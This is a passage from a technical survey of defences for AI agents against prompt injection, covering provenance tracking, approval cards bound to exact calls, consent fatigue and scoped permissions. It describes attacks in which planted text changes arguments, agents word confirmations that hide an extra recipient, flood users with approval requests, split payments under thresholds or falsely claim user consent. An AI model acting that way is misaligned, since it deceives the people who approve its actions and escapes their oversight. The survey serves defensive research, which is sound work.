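send_message(address, "The annual licence costs " + price)
```

Each `extract` call asks the quarantined model a question. An instruction planted in the price list cannot add a line to the program, but it could change the model's answer, so that `price` contains a false figure or a whole paragraph with false bank details. Accepting only a number for `price` would block the paragraph but not the false figure.

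An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and who may read it. `address` is tagged as coming from the letter, and the body as coming from the price list. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The policy for `send_message` could allow only recipients that the user typed or that appear in the customer database. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a mathematical model of such systems, works through a similar program in which an address taken from an untrusted e-mail is still labelled untrusted when the policy is checked. In a variant, a secret body may go only to recipients on an approved list.

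Much of the testing uses AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in office, banking, travel and chat settings, and planted attacks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of the attacks. Tallam and Miller report that it completed 67% of the tasks, and attribute many of the failures to treating all untrusted input as equally risky. They propose combining provenance with risk tiers. An untrusted argument would then require a quick confirmation if the call changes only the user's own environment, and stricter checks if the call is irreversible or visible to outsiders.

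Peters-Gill and colleagues split the AgentDojo tasks among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attacked tasks with each of five models. Without CaMeL, 12.9% of attacks succeeded on average. With CaMeL in each agent, 0.2% succeeded. In each of those successful attacks, untrusted text had entered one agent's instructions to another, as in the example with Julie. To fix this, they split each request between agents into an instruction that must not depend on any tool's output and variables that the receiving agent's planning model cannot read. No attack succeeded against this version.

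The average combines very different results for different models. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because attackers who adapt to a model have succeeded against every frontier model in other tests. Their results show that attackers could not add actions to CaMeL's plan. But they ran CaMeL without policies on data flow, so the results do not show whether private data can leave in the body of a message that the plan already includes.

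Agents complete fewer tasks with CaMeL, because the privileged model must write a program for data it has not seen. On a separate benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Keeping provenance between agents reduced it by another 3.2 points on average. *CaMeLoT* (2026) criticises CaMeL's policies as "temporally local", a limitation for rules about a sequence of calls, such as one that requires a review before any message leaves the company.

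### Different rules for different arguments

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a provenance check that treats each call as a unit cannot distinguish some legitimate calls from attacks. In its example, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and e-mail the summary to her manager. The page has to influence the body of the e-mail but should not influence the recipient. In an attack, the page supplies both. If a monitor records only that text from the page influenced the call, it has the same information in both cases, so it must either block the legitimate message or allow the attack.

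Their system, PACT, assigns each argument a role, such as target, command, credential or content. It also ranks sources by trust, from the system's own constants through the user and tool outputs down to external text. If a value *v* combines material from sources *s*₁, …, *sₙ*, it gets the lowest trust among them:

trust(*v*) = min { trust(*s*₁), …, trust(*sₙ*) }.

The call may run only if every argument meets the minimum level for its role. A recipient needs at least the user's level, while a message body may come from external text. In the example, the summary is allowed as the body, but a recipient taken from the page is not allowed.

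In Fan and colleagues' AgentDojo tests with five models, PACT and CaMeL both stopped every attack on the three strongest. With these three models, PACT completed 38.1% to 46.4% of tasks and CaMeL completed 28.9% to 30.9%. Fan and colleagues class CaMeL as a system that judges whole calls, but Peters-Gill and colleagues describe CaMeL policies as able to examine individual arguments. Part of the difference in task completion may therefore come from the policies used in the comparison.

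PACT depends on correct labels, which are difficult to produce automatically. On 20 real MCP tools, the system assigned the right role to 87.1% of arguments and the right origin to 77.4% of values. An argument called `query` is especially hard to label because it may be a search phrase in one tool and a command in another. PACT treats doubtful cases strictly, which protects the user but blocks some legitimate calls.

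Trust levels do not protect secrets, because a password file may be perfectly trustworthy. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, therefore add a set of permitted readers to each label. When an agent combines data with reader sets *R*₁ and *R*₂, only people in both sets may read the result:

*R* = *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂.

A message may go out only if all its recipients are in *R*. Suppose staff and customers may read the price list, but only staff may read the contracts. Once the office assistant has read both, it may write to staff but not to the customer. The rule would also stop the leak in Qu and colleagues' example if the teammate is not a permitted reader of the settings file. A gateway between MCP clients and servers can apply the rule, but it has to check what a tool will read as well as what the agent has already read. One of the test tools reads a confidential ledger and e-mails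 it in a single call, so a check based only on earlier reads would allow the call.

Because the reader set can only shrink, an agent that has opened one confidential file may be unable to finish its work. APPA can send a temporary branch of the agent to read the file and return one answer from a fixed list, such as "approved" or "rejected". The main agent then keeps its permissions, though a manipulated branch can still return the wrong answer. Kravchenko and colleagues report no successful attacks in 1,320 protected test episodes and task completion rates from 64.2% to 91%.

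### Context-to-Execution Integrity

Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI), Santos-Grueiro's 2026 design, applies the same idea later in the process. CaMeL controls how the agent makes its plan, while CXI checks each call the model proposes just before it runs. The value of each protected field must come from a source entitled to set it. If the receiving system will interpret a payload, such as a command or a change to source code, CXI requires authorisation for the payload's exact effect. It also requires permission for the call to happen at that moment, so a planted sentence can't make a harmless call run fifty times.

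Santos-Grueiro measured how often models propose unauthorised field values or calls when they write calls freely. Four models proposed 240 actions, which included 45 unauthorised field values and 16 unauthorised calls, and the gate let none of them run. On AgentDojo, 720 episodes under six set-ups produced 199 safely completed tasks. In the protected set-ups, the gate authorised 204 actions, none with an unauthorised field, effect or call.

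Santos-Grueiro also breaks down the 169 of 400 coding episodes that did not end in safe completion. In 73, the software could not parse the model's output. In 61, the proposed change was not authorised, and in 35 an authorised change ran but did not solve the task. The gate therefore accounts for at most about a third of the failures.

The finding of no unauthorised effects depends on the policy, because an effect counts as unauthorised only if the policy forbids it. To write the policy, Santos-Grueiro had to classify 149 fields across 24 destinations, such as a file system or a code repository. A first audit found 18 problems, half of them severe, including payloads that could change behaviour but had been treated as plain data. Santos-Grueiro corrected these before the final evaluation, but another organisation would have to find the problems in its own policy.

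### Attacks that change only an argument

Many tests of prompt injection try to make the agent call a tool the user did not ask for. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, studied attacks that leave the intended action in place and change only a value. For example, a user might ask an agent to pay a known supplier, but an attacker-controlled note gives a different account number, so the money goes to the wrong account.

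Wang and colleagues built 144 pairs of cases from AgentDojo, with an attack in one case of each pair. They counted an attack as successful if the attacker's value appeared in a call that ran. The table gives their results for the model Qwen3.6-27B. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model treats it as data, and DRIFT checks calls against a plan and constraints on their parameters. AuthorityFlow is Wang and colleagues' own defence.

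| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 3.5% | 93.1% |
| Spotlighting | 92.4% | 25.7% | 69.4% |
| DRIFT | 86.1% | 44.4% | 39.6% |
| AuthorityFlow | 82.6% | 27.1% | 9.0% |
| CaMeL with policies | 43.8% | 29.2% | 0.7% |

Spotlighting, which Chrome for Developers also recommends as one layer of defence, does little here because the model may treat the wrong account number as fact without following any planted command. CaMeL stopped 143 of the 144 attacks but completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks.

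Before examining a call, AuthorityFlow uses the user's request to decide which sources may determine which facts. It then traces each argument to its supporting text and checks that the text supports the value and that the text's source is allowed to determine that value. The source check matters most, since attack success rose to 62.5% without it. Trust also has to depend on the task. When Wang and colleagues replaced the task-specific rules with fixed trust in each source, the agent completed only 59.7% of ordinary tasks.

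AuthorityFlow relies on a second model for these judgements, so its protection varies with that model. With Llama-3.3-70B as the checker, 24.3% of attacks succeeded. Wang and colleagues designed both the defence and the benchmark. The agents in their main comparison, Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-4o, are weaker than the current leading models. Without a defence, 57.6% of attacks on GPT-4o succeeded.

### When the task itself needs free text

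Some arguments must accept free text. An agent that summarises a web page must put text from the page into the message body, and a coding agent must write code. Provenance rules deliberately allow this, so they cannot stop harmful text inside a field where outside content belongs. Fan and colleagues exclude such attacks from PACT's guarantee. Flattering text can also sway the agent's judgement under these rules, as it can under CaMeL's fixed plans.

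For code, the host can check the result instead of the text that produced it. CXI works out what a proposed change would do to the repository, including which files it touches and their old and new contents. It rejects changes that fall outside the permitted paths, switch off automated tests, or add commands that run at installation. A change can pass all these checks and still be wrong. In an audit of 40 tasks that had passed, 11 needed human review for reasons such as missing tests or outdated information.

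No comparable calculation exists for the effect of a paragraph on its reader. A developer can reduce the free text by having code write the greeting, the price and the bank details, leaving the model only the sentences between them. The host can fix the recipient in advance and remove links. If the model still has to write something important, the tool can save a draft instead of sending it. Saving a draft in the user's mailbox reaches no outsider and is easy to undo, so the call belongs in the mutating tier. The user can then read the message before deciding whether to send it.

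## What a confirmation must show and bind

Reading a draft before sending it protects the user only if the server then sends the same text to the same recipient. Every confirmation has this weakness. Even if a gate pauses the right call and asks the user about it, a "yes" may still send an attacker's message, because the question, the answer and the waiting call all pass through software that an attacker may influence.

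*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) compares an agent's approval step with the second factor in a login, such as a code on the user's phone. The code helps because a thief who has the password does not have the phone. It adds nothing if the user types both the password and the code into the same fake website. By the same reasoning, an approval protects an action only if an attacker who controls the agent cannot produce the approval and the approval covers exactly the call that runs.

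### How a confirmation can carry an attack

The model often writes the confirmation question. Before it calls `send_message`, the office assistant might write "Shall I send the customer the price?" in the chat. If a line planted in the price list makes the model change the recipient, the same line can make it omit that change from the question. The user then agrees to send the price to the customer, but the host runs a call that sends it to someone else.

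A server can also word the question, through elicitation. Kodathala and colleagues tested MCP's Python SDK and found that it passes the server's message to the client unchanged, including invisible characters. In one test, the message imitated the labels of a trustworthy dialog while the tool paid a different account from the one displayed. In another, a payment of 10 and a payment of 10,000 to a different recipient produced identical questions, and both ran after the answer "accept". These tests used form mode, but the specification directs sensitive interactions to URL mode.

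The answer can also come from the wrong source, since anyone who can write in a chat can answer a question asked there. Kodathala and colleagues cite a case from the red-team study *Agents of Chaos* in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the agent's owner. In another case, two agents rightly distrusted an e-mail but checked it by asking a Discord account that the attacker might also have controlled. Sometimes the answer can come from the agent's own program, without another person. In the simplest case, the model sets the confirmation flag itself. If the approval code runs in the same program as the agent, an attacker who controls that program can also supply the answer.

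Finally, the call can change after the user has approved an accurate description of it. If the approval refers only to a tool or a session, the agent can use it for different arguments. If the host saves a paused task and reloads it later, someone may have edited the arguments in between. An approval that stays valid after the call has run may release the same payment twice.

### Five requirements

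These weaknesses lead to five requirements:

- An approval covers one exact call with all its arguments. This is effect binding.
- It works once and expires after a short time.
- Code that the model cannot influence builds the text of the question from the call itself. This is trusted rendering.
- The answer comes through a channel that the agent cannot write to.
- The gate limits how many questions an agent can raise.

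The gate can test the first two mechanically. Let *C* put a call into a standard form and let *H* compute a hash of the result. An approval consists of a hash *h*, an identifier *n* and an expiry time *t*, and *U* is the set of identifiers already used. The gate may run a call *c* only if

*H*(*C*(*c*)) = *h*, *n* ∉ *U* and the current time is no later than *t*.

The gate must also verify that the answer came from the user's device. No such check can show that the user read and understood the question, so the wording matters as much as the comparison of hashes. The limit on requests also protects the user, since an agent that can ask repeatedly may eventually get a careless "yes".

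Common forms of approval meet some of these requirements but not others:

| Approval | Weakness |
|---|---|
| A "yes" in the agent's chat | The agent can write the question, and other people may be able to answer it. |
| A phone notification worded by the agent | The user approves a description of the call. |
| A one-time code | The code does not identify a call, so it can release any call. |
| Approval of a whole task or session | The agent can choose new arguments afterwards. |
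| A card with only the payee and amount | The user cannot check the other arguments. |

### The payment rule

European payment law has required something similar of banks for years. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (European Commission, 2018) calls it dynamic linking. Under Article 5, the payer must be aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and the code the bank accepts must correspond to the original amount and payee. A thief who intercepts the code for a 50-euro payment to a bookshop therefore cannot use it to send 5,000 euros to another account.

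The regulation does not prescribe a technique. The European Banking Authority (EBA) explains that the payer's own device therefore need not compute the code. In another answer, the EBA says that the authentication for a batch of payments must be specific to the total amount and the payees. The person who asked noted that one batch might contain thousands of account numbers. An agent that asks to close 200 tickets at once raises the same difficulty. A single hash can cover the whole list, but a person is unlikely to read 200 lines.

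The payee and amount matter most in a bank transfer, but a message also has a body, and changing it can be as harmful as changing the recipient. Kodathala and colleagues compared, in simulation, a confirmation card that showed only the payee and amount with one that showed every argument. Attacks succeeded 20% of the time with the short card and 6% with the full one, because the short card did not show an e-mail's subject, body or extra recipient. They assumed how often the simulated reader would overlook each kind of difference, so the gap is more informative than the percentages.

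### One message from call to execution

Kodathala and colleagues built a reference design called Agent Step-Up (ASU). Its gate, which they call a gateway, runs on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach. The steps below apply a simplified version of ASU to the office assistant's reply about the annual licence.

1. **Standard form.** The same call can take many forms in JSON, since the order of the fields, the spacing and the capitals in an e-mail address may all vary. The gateway converts them to one spelling, known as a canonical form. It also refuses arguments that the tool's schema does not list, so a second recipient cannot enter through an unexpected field. The result might be:

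```json
{"args":{"body":"The annual licence costs 1,200 euros.","to":"customer@example.com"},"session":"s-12","tool":"send_message","user":"u-7"}
```

2. **Hash.** The gateway computes *h*, a 256-bit hash of this text, with the standard function SHA-256. It stores the call and the hash together with an identifier and an expiry time, say ten minutes ahead. The agent receives only the identifier.

3. **Card.** The gateway builds the question from the stored call:

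```text
SEND A MESSAGE
To:    "customer@example.com"
Body:  "The annual licence costs 1,200 euros."
Expires in 10 minutes

Explanation written by the assistant (not checked):
"Replying to the price enquiry."
```

4. **Answer.** The user reads the card on a phone and approves it with a passkey, a cryptographic key held on that device. The phone signs the hash and the identifier. The agent has no access to the key and cannot produce the signature.

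5. **Execution.** The gateway verifies the signature, marks the approval as used and runs the call that it stored in step 2.

Suppose the agent returns after the approval with the same identifier but with `customer@example.net` as the recipient. The three changed letters produce a new hash *h*′ that doesn't match *h*, so the gateway runs nothing. A given different call has about a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of having the same hash. If the agent sends only the identifier, the gateway runs the stored call and the message goes to the address on the card. To reach the new address, the agent has to request a new approval, and the user sees a new card.

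The hash cannot catch an address that the model got wrong from the start. The card and the call would both contain `customer@example.net`, the hashes would match, and only the user could stop the message. The card therefore has to make such details easy to see. ASU puts every recipient in quotation marks in the title, makes unusual characters visible and marks values that it has shortened. It keeps argument names separate from its own labels, so an agent cannot invent a field that looks official. Two different calls must also never produce the same card. That rule would have exposed the payment of 10,000 in the MCP test.

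An MCP server can adopt part of this design without a separate gateway. It could put the hash in the protected `requestState`, use fixed code to generate the question from the arguments, and compare hashes when the client repeats the call. It would still have to trust the host to report the user's answer accurately.

Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols, to prove that ASU binds each approval to one call and uses it only once. Their proof that a person approved that call assumes that the person decides from the card's trusted fields, that only the owner can register the first passkey, and that the web page displays the same call that the phone signs. The last assumption is necessary because a phone does not itself display what a passkey signs. When they removed any one of the three assumptions, Tamarin found an attack.

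### How well the card and the binding work

Kodathala and colleagues tested binding with three scripted attacks. They changed the arguments after approval, reused an approval, and swapped a file link between approval and execution. Each attack succeeded every time when the approval covered only the task or session, and never succeeded against ASU.

To test the card, they gave approval requests to 15 current language models from nine companies, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. In one example, a user had asked an agent to e-mail a report to their boss, and the agent's call included an extra recipient that its description omitted. All 15 models approved the request when they saw only the description and refused it when they saw the card built from the call. One model justified its approval with "The action matches the user's request exactly", then refused the card because the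 user had not requested the extra recipient.

Across 23 attacks, the models refused 30% of requests when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw the card. Individual models' refusal rates ranged from 13% to 52% with the description and from 90% to 100% with the card. Much of this difference follows from the test's design, because if the description omits the extra recipient, a reader without other information has nothing to object to. The result is therefore better evidence that agents' descriptions are a poor basis for approval than that these models are perceptive.

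The card also made the models refuse some legitimate requests. They refused none of 11 harmless requests when they judged from the description, but refused in 16% of decisions when they judged from the card. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test, which used placeholder text instead of real messages, and the models objected to sending a placeholder. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. If every correct refusal that mentioned a placeholder had counted as a miss, the models would still have caught 92% of the attacks.

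A larger simulation used 609 pairs of user tasks and attacks from AgentDojo. The agent claimed to be making the call that the user wanted while it requested another. When the agent worded the card, 54% of the attacks succeeded. With ASU's card and a simulated approver that compared it perfectly with the task, 3% succeeded, all through calls that the policy allowed without approval. When the approver instead believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on the screen, 54% succeeded even with ASU's card. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%. The explanation had little effect on the 15 language models, changing at most two of each model's 34 decisions when the card was also present. Nobody has yet tested whether people are as hard to mislead, so leaving the explanation off the card is the cautious choice.

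### Approval in existing agent software

The same study examined how ten software kits handle approval. Some kits have more than one approval feature, which gave twelve rows of results. Kodathala and colleagues could measure effect binding in eight. Three passed, one passed in part and four failed:

| Result | Approval feature | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | OpenAI Agents SDK | It rejects a resumed call whose arguments have changed. |
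| Pass | AutoGen's approval of code | It runs exactly the code that the user approved. |
| Pass | MCP's Python kit | The arguments stayed on the server in the test. |
| Partial | Google ADK | It rejects a mismatched answer, but someone who can edit the saved session can change the arguments. |
| Fail | LangGraph and Agno | They run whatever arguments the saved task contains when it resumes. |
| Fail | Pydantic AI | It takes the arguments from a message history that the caller supplies. |
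| Fail | CrewAI's check before each call | Later code can change arguments that an earlier check approved. |

To exploit the failing cases, an attacker needs access to the paused task or to code inside the application, so a sentence planted in a file would not be enough on its own. A developer can remove much of this weakness by letting only a trusted service resume tasks. The results describe each kit's default behavior, which may change in a new version.

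Other weaknesses were more widespread. In five rows, an approved call ran twice if someone restored an earlier copy of the task and resumed it. Kodathala and colleagues could check seven features for a limit on the number of waiting requests, and none had one. In five kits, a single model turn produced 20 waiting requests. By their reading, no kit creates a signed record that an outsider could later use to verify what the user approved.

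Two specialised systems, Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Microsoft's governance toolkit, did better. Both tie an approval to the details of the action, and every attempt to change a bound detail failed. Binding is not enough, however. The payment protocol's sample card displays a name that the merchant chooses, but the approval covers the merchant's identifier, so two different payees can look the same to the user.

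### What the stronger design did not improve

The phone had no measurable benefit. Kodathala and colleagues compared ASU with the same trusted card shown on the agent's own computer, without a phone or a signature. Results were identical in 137 of 140 combinations of attack and approver, and a different feature explained the other three. However, they did not test an attacker who had taken over the computer's screen, which is when a separate device should help. A signature also matters when someone later has to prove what the user approved. For a home user whose computer has not been compromised, a well-made dialog may be enough.

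Limiting the number of questions helped only partly. ASU allows one open question per session, merges identical requests, accepts at most six calls a minute and locks the agent out after three refusals. Without these limits, an agent that raised up to 30 requests in a session always succeeded. With them, it succeeded in 45% to 60% of sessions against a simulated person who sometimes overlooked a detail. Every extra question gives the attacker another chance, so a strict gate might stop the whole task after one refusal of a high-tier call.

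Approval also cannot stop a call that the user is never asked to approve. In one scenario, the policy required approval only for large payments, so the agent made ten small ones. This always worked until the policy also counted the total. In another, the agent claimed that the user had requested a change to its memory, and under the policy that claim was enough to skip approval.

Every approver in these experiments was a language model or a short program with assumed behavior, not a person. Kodathala and colleagues state that their results do not show how often people catch an attack.

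### One-use permits in Agenra and LEANGUARD

Two other designs from 2026 treat an approval as a single-use permit for a call. Both check calls with code written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify proofs about a program.

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to send the public part of a report to Alice. A reviewer approves one send with one body and one recipient. The permit records the operation, the arguments and the stored values they came from. If the agent edits the summary, the permit no longer applies. The agent also needs a new permit if it produces the same summary again, word for word, because the text is a new value with its own history. ASU would treat the two identical texts alike. Agenra's rule means asking the reviewer an extra question, but it prevents text from an unknown source from being sent under an existing approval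 just because the words match.

Agenra marks the permit as used before the tool runs and does not restore it if the tool fails. This prevents the duplicate e-mail that a retry after a lost connection can cause, but it also means that a call that fails because the mail server is briefly unavailable still uses up the permit.

A permit does not override the other rules. If policy forbids sending confidential data, a reviewer cannot release the raw report by approving it. Policy separately limits the total number of sends. When Shivakumar and colleagues raised this limit from one to two, a second message could go out with a fresh approval but not with the used permit. Their proof assumes that the application handles one call at a time and that only trusted code issues permits. It does not cover whether the reviewer made a good decision.

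*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) binds a confirmation to the action, its arguments, the resource it affects, the details that the user saw and the state of the data at that moment. Suppose someone approves a change to ticket 42, and a customer then adds a complaint to the ticket. A hash of the call alone would still match, but LEANGUARD's confirmation would no longer be valid, so the agent would have to ask again. On a busy help desk this could cause many repeated requests for confirmation, so the recorded state should include only facts that matter to the decision.

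| | ASU | Agenra | LEANGUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The approval covers | the call, user and session | the call and the stored values behind its arguments | the call, the details shown and the state of the data |
| It lasts | until a set expiry time | for the current task | up to ten minutes in one test policy |
| The call uses it up | before it runs | before it runs, even if it fails | before it runs, even if the outcome is unknown |
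| The answer comes from | a passkey on the user's phone | a reviewer whom the design trusts | a confirmation screen, which a model simulated in the tests |

Even with exact binding, a system that infers consent from a chat can attach the wrong decision to the right call, as LEANGUARD's tests show. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, LEANGUARD stopped 1,702 calls, of which 338 were changes that the customer had not confirmed. But a separate model stood in for the confirmation screen and inferred from the conversation whether the customer had agreed. It made mistakes, including an approval that left out the customer's payment limit. LEANGUARD's proof does not cover this inference. ASU avoids the inference because the user answers a card that displays the call.

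The ten-minute limit comes from the policy for another benchmark. LEANGUARD stopped most attacks there, but Sankar and colleagues issued no confirmations, so the result does not measure how well expiring confirmations work.

### When permitted steps complete a forbidden workflow

An approval can meet all five requirements and still let through something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A planted note from a supplier leads the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into `report.csv`. Several steps later, the agent asks for permission to send that file to the auditor.

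The auditor is an approved recipient, the tool is permitted and the file name is ordinary. A trusted card would describe the call correctly, and the hash would match. The call is wrong because of the file's history. The user might notice the problem by opening the file, but the request gives them no reason to.

Hossain and colleagues designed a screen that presents this history. A trusted program records the agent's actual calls and tracks which data went into each file. If the agent writes a file *z*′ from inputs *z*₁, …, *zₖ*, the record *L* of the file's origins includes those of every input:

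*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*zₖ*).

A proper summary also comes from the invoice rows, so the program has to check how the agent produced the file as well as where the data came from. The screen quotes the user's restriction, shows the exact call and states that the combined effect would be to send the auditor an attachment built from raw invoice rows. It links this statement to the recorded steps and leaves the user to judge whether the restriction forbids sending the attachment.

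Eighty volunteers each used one of four screens, with 20 volunteers per screen. Each volunteer decided on six legitimate requests and six that broke the user's restrictions.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
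| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People approved 43.3% of the unsafe requests even when they could see the exact arguments. The language models in the study by Kodathala and colleagues did far better with their card, but that card contained the evidence, whereas judging two-thirds of the unsafe requests shown to people required knowledge of earlier steps. A card that displays one call perfectly is therefore only a minimum for tasks with many steps.

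The evidence for the new screen is weaker than the table suggests. After adjustment for the type and length of the task, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the true effect could be zero. Giving people the history and the restriction at all produced the larger improvement, but they took more than twice as long as with the short description and refused slightly more legitimate requests. Where a violation depended on several intermediate steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either the log or the new screen.

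The volunteers always saw correct statements. In practice, the recording program must first detect the violation, and in a separate test it detected 107 of 120. When the program blocked suspicious calls by itself, one agent's forbidden actions fell from 52 to 6 across 120 attacked runs, and the number of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 104 to 100. With incomplete records, the program found only 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong statement could make people less careful than a plain log would, but they have not yet tested how people respond to wrong statements.

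## Standing permissions, consent fatigue and automated approvers

Careful approval takes time. In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers spent a median of 33 seconds on each request when the screen showed the call's history and consequence. At that pace, approving 100 calls takes 55 minutes, and few people will spend that long on an assistant meant to save them work. Many products therefore offer a standing permission, which covers later calls without asking the user again. This is usually an "Always Allow" button, which turns call-time consent back into approval of the tool.

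### One hundred calls under three policies

Suppose the office assistant also handles tickets and makes 100 calls in an afternoon: 80 to `read_file` (which the host has rated read-only), 15 to `set_status` (rated mutating) and 5 to `send_message` (rated high).

| The host asks about | Questions | Time at 33 seconds each | Calls that run without a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every call | 100 | 55 minutes | None |
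| Mutating and high calls | 20 | 11 minutes | 80 reads |
| High calls only | 5 | 3 minutes | 80 reads and 15 status changes |

The first policy requires the user to review every call, but the five messages arrive among 95 other questions, and the user may approve them out of habit. This decline in attention is called consent fatigue.

Under the second policy, a read can bring a password file or a planted instruction into the model's context without the user noticing, although the user would still see any resulting message. Under the third, the user doesn't see status changes either. If a planted instruction makes the agent close the wrong ticket, perhaps nobody will notice until the customer complains.

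Suppose the host asks about every call and the user clicks "Always Allow" the first time each tool appears. The user answers three questions, and the other 97 calls run unseen. That is only two more unseen calls than under the third policy, but the 97 include four messages, which could go to any address.

### Evidence of consent fatigue

Browser makers faced the same problem earlier. Akhawe and Felt recorded more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome for *Alice in Warningland* (2013). Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's, but they clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about a site's encryption. People do heed some warnings, so a high approval rate is not inevitable.

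The largest figures for agents come from Anthropic's records of Claude Code. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and that fatigue appeared within weeks of launch. By August 2026, the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone do not show that users were careless, because a careful user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% were harmless.

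In an experiment reported in the same article, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue made matters worse, but most testers who saw the command early approved it too, before fatigue could have built up. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so project owners might be more careful.

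Smaller studies suggest why people switch off permission prompts. When Li and colleagues screened 16 users of AI agents, three said they read prompts carefully and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, actions ran under automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative; for example, it showed a command that runs a script but not what the script does. Some reports had both problems.

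A long record of approvals does not reliably show what a user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A host that bases new standing permissions on such a record could automatically allow calls that the user had approved only out of fatigue.

### Rules that postpone the decision

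Users could instead write their rules before the agent starts, when they are not tired or in a hurry. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of those actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

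One group decided on every action. For a second group, a model had allowed eight actions in advance and left the other ten for the group to decide, including all seven that overreached. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Who decided | Questions per person | Overreach approved when asked | Overreach blocked in total |
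|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| A model, then the user | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The third group was asked fewer questions than the first but approved more overreach. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, users had approved 133 at the prompt, and 15 ran under an "allow" rule. All the simulated requests for private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without hindering the task. But the participants could not know that when they wrote the rule, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask".

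The study does not show that writing rules makes people careless. The third group saw an overreaching action only if the relevant rule was "ask", so its approval rate leaves out people who had already chosen "never". After correction for multiple comparisons, the third group's total blocking differed reliably from the first group's but not from the second's. Some of the approvals may also be good consent. Between 84% and 100% of each group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, a step the task had not mentioned but a traveller might welcome.

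A host cannot assume that users will answer more carefully if it asks fewer questions. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to a recipient the user has approved several times but asking about new recipients.

### ConLeash and scoped permission

Narrow rules are tedious to write by hand. ConLeash, the system that Li and colleagues built for MCP hosts, derives them from the user's answers. It sits between host and server and describes each call by four components:

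φ = ⟨*i*, *o*, *τ*, *E*⟩

Here *i* is the input scope (where the data comes from), *o* is the output destination, *τ* is the sensitivity of the data and *E* is the set of effects, such as reading, writing or deleting. An approved boundary φ′ has the same four components. It covers a new call only if every component fits:

φ ⊑ φ′ if and only if *i* ⊑ *i*′, *o* ⊑ *o*′, *τ* ⊑ *τ*′ and *E* ⊆ *E*′.

The sign ⊑ means "lies within". A single file lies within its folder, and the folder lies within the local disk. Permission to read and write covers a call that only reads, but permission to read does not cover a call that deletes. The call runs if an approved boundary covers it; otherwise, ConLeash asks the user.

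In Li and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to answer a product inquiry, and the agent calls `fs.search` to find the price in `/project/sales/`. A dialog offers to allow searches in the current file or in the whole sales folder, and the user picks the folder. This choice creates a boundary for reading from that folder into the model's context, so the next search there runs without another dialog.

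Later the agent calls `fs.search` on `/home/`, which holds the user's other files. The tool name is the same and the call still only reads, but the input scope now lies outside the sales folder. ConLeash asks again because a single failed component is enough to require it. A host with "Always Allow" set for `fs.search` would run both searches. Li and colleagues add that tying such a rule to one project in Claude Code would not help, because the project setting determines when the rule is active, not where the tool may search.

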